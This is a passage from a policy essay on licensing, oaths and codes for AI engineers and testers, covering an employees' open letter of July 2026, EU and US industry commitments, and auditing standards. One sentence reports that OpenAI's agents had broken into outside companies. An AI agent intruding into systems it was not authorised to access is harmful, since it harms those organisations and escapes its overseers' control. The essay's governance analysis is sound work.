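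Under this proposal, engineers would have to complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards that the profession wrote for each field. The profession would discipline its own members. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard of care could face a malpractice claim, while one who had followed the profession's standards could cite them as a defence. This would help our tester, who can currently cite only the company's own plan.

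A compulsory licence addresses both problems from the start of this section. The manager could not replace the tester with an unlicensed person, and neither could a rival in the same country, so both companies would face the same delay. But this works only if the standard specifies how much testing is enough. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is new and its members do not agree on standards. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create a profession, since its institutions would push engineers to agree. That may be right for medical diagnosis, where researchers already know how to test a tool, but it is less convincing for the most advanced models, because even Anthropic's specialists could not tell whether some of them had crossed a threshold.

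The National Society of Professional Engineers has the narrower aim of making licensed engineers responsible for AI where public safety is at stake. State licensing boards already exist, so this would need fewer new institutions. But many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and lawmakers would have to end that exemption before the proposal affected an AI company's staff.

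Other proposals would leave membership voluntary. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) drafts a "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers, named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as a starting point for people who know the field better. Most of its promises are general, such as using one's skills "to improve human life, not diminish it", but one surprisingly strict promise is not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Read literally, this would forbid publishing a model's weights, since nobody can take them back. In the trials of honesty oaths, the most effective wording changed behaviour by only a few percentage points, so an oath that some engineers take is unlikely to hold back a whole industry.

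The UK government has concentrated on the people who provide AI assurance, which means independent checking of an AI system for a client or regulator. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a group of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills this work requires. These could later lead to professional certification.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Who would enforce it | What a breach would cost |
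|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's licence | Everyone who builds commercial AI products | The profession | The licence and the right to work; perhaps damages |
| The engineers' society's licence | Engineers responsible for AI that affects public safety | State boards | The licence |
| Suskind's oath | Engineers who choose to take it | Nobody | Reputation and self-respect |
| UK assurance profession | Independent assessors who choose to join | A future professional body | Little at first; later perhaps a certificate |

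### Objections to a licence

"AI engineer" is hard to define because a new model depends on researchers, programmers, data contractors, security staff and the managers who choose its release date. Covering all of them would require thousands of people to hold a licence for work that may never endanger anyone. If the definition covers only people with "engineer" in their title, companies can change the titles. AI systems also increasingly do the work, and Anthropic expects that they may one day produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments.

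It might be better to license only the people who certify releases. European law requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch of a medicine, but does not try to license everyone who helps make it. An AI law could likewise require a licensed person with no responsibility for the schedule to certify, before a release, that the required tests were complete. Far fewer people would need licenses, and a product manager, whom a code for testers would not cover, could no longer approve the release alone.

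Protectionism is a more familiar danger. A profession that controls entry can raise its members' pay by admitting fewer people, and can write standards that suit them. Sharma devotes part of the article to countering this risk. In AI, a few large companies have much of the expertise, so their employees would probably write the first standards. They might sincerely believe that good testing requires equipment and staff that only their employers can afford. Adding public members to the standards committee would help, and so would letting people qualify by examination wherever they had learned the work.

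A licence also applies only in the country that issues it, so an American board could not discipline the staff of a Chinese company such as Z.ai. Lawmakers could partly solve this by applying the requirement to any product sold in their country, wherever the company built it. The European Union does this with medicines by requiring a Qualified Person to certify imported batches too. Such a rule would work fairly well for a model that a company offers to paying customers through its own servers, but it would do little about weights that anyone can download from abroad.

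The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. The ACM opposed the idea in 1999 as premature. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the country's engineering licence exams, introduced one for software engineering. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council last gave it in April 2019.

The exam failed because too few people took it. Most software engineers could get a job without the qualification, and few employers asked for it, so engineers had little reason to study. An AI licence that the law required for approving certain products would not have that problem, so the exam's failure is a weaker objection to a compulsory licence than it may seem. But it does count against the hope that a voluntary licence would gradually become normal. It also suggests that lawmakers would have to impose a licence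 on a workforce that has shown little desire for one.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Staff at rival companies can also act together without a licence. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into outside companies, employees of several AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

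In a letter, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, and no signatory promised to refuse any work.

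Michael Davis's argument depends on people knowing that others in their position will act as they do. The letter provided some of that knowledge by showing worried researchers at one company the names of colleagues at its rivals. It also went to someone who could bind all the companies at once. An agreement among competitors to delay their products might break competition law, so companies that wanted a joint slowdown had a reason to involve a government.

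However, signing the letter does not show that someone would refuse to approve a release. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement accepting that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". According to Axios, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Employees who sign a letter that their employer supports take little risk. Refusing to approve their own company's product would be much riskier, particularly since OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October.

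A conditional pledge would be a better test of testers' resolve, and safer for the first people to sign. Testers at several companies could each promise not to approve a model after an incomplete review, with the promise taking effect only once, say, 70% of the testers at every participating company had signed. An outside organisation would keep the names secret until then, so nobody would be exposed if too few people signed. Once the pledge took effect, each tester would know that testers at rival companies had made the same promise, which a published code alone cannot guarantee.

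Such a pledge would still have weaknesses. American labour law mainly protects employees who act together over their pay and conditions, so it might not protect a joint refusal over a product's safety. Companies could assign final approval to someone who had not signed the pledge. The pledge would also have to define an incomplete review, which means deciding how many tests are enough. Nobody appears to have organised such a pledge for AI testers yet.

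### Rules that bind several companies at once

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI protects whistleblowers and recommends a minimum time for outside tests. In its safety and security chapter, companies that sign also agree to define who is responsible for serious risks at each level, from the board down. The executive who monitors those risks must not also run the business activities that create them, such as research or product development. Robert Lund's dual role at Thiokol would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

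Signatories also agree to promote a healthy "risk culture". The code lists signs of one, such as leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. Another sign is an anonymous survey showing that employees feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Boeing's surveys show how useful this could be, but the companies do not have to publish the results. A company could also satisfy much of the list through good communication without changing its release dates.

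Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. At OpenAI's recent revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $800 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation under California's law. The Act also covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, so a careful company has some assurance that its rivals face the same duties there.

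The American equivalent is much newer and has no such penalties. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

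The accord includes Meta, which stayed out of the European code, and it applies the same dates to most of the leading American developers, so submitting to an audit puts any one of them at less of a disadvantage. But none of the six developers is Chinese, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. The companies must also choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due, which is an awkward order.

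Each company apparently hires its own auditor, so the problem of the more willing reviewer could recur among auditing firms. An auditor who insists on all ninety tests may lose the contract to a firm that accepts thirty. Davis's argument applies more directly here than inside an AI company. A few auditing firms will probably work for several rival developers, and if they all followed the same published standard, a developer would gain little by changing auditors. The British plan for an assurance profession could eventually provide such a standard, but the six companies have to choose their auditors within weeks.
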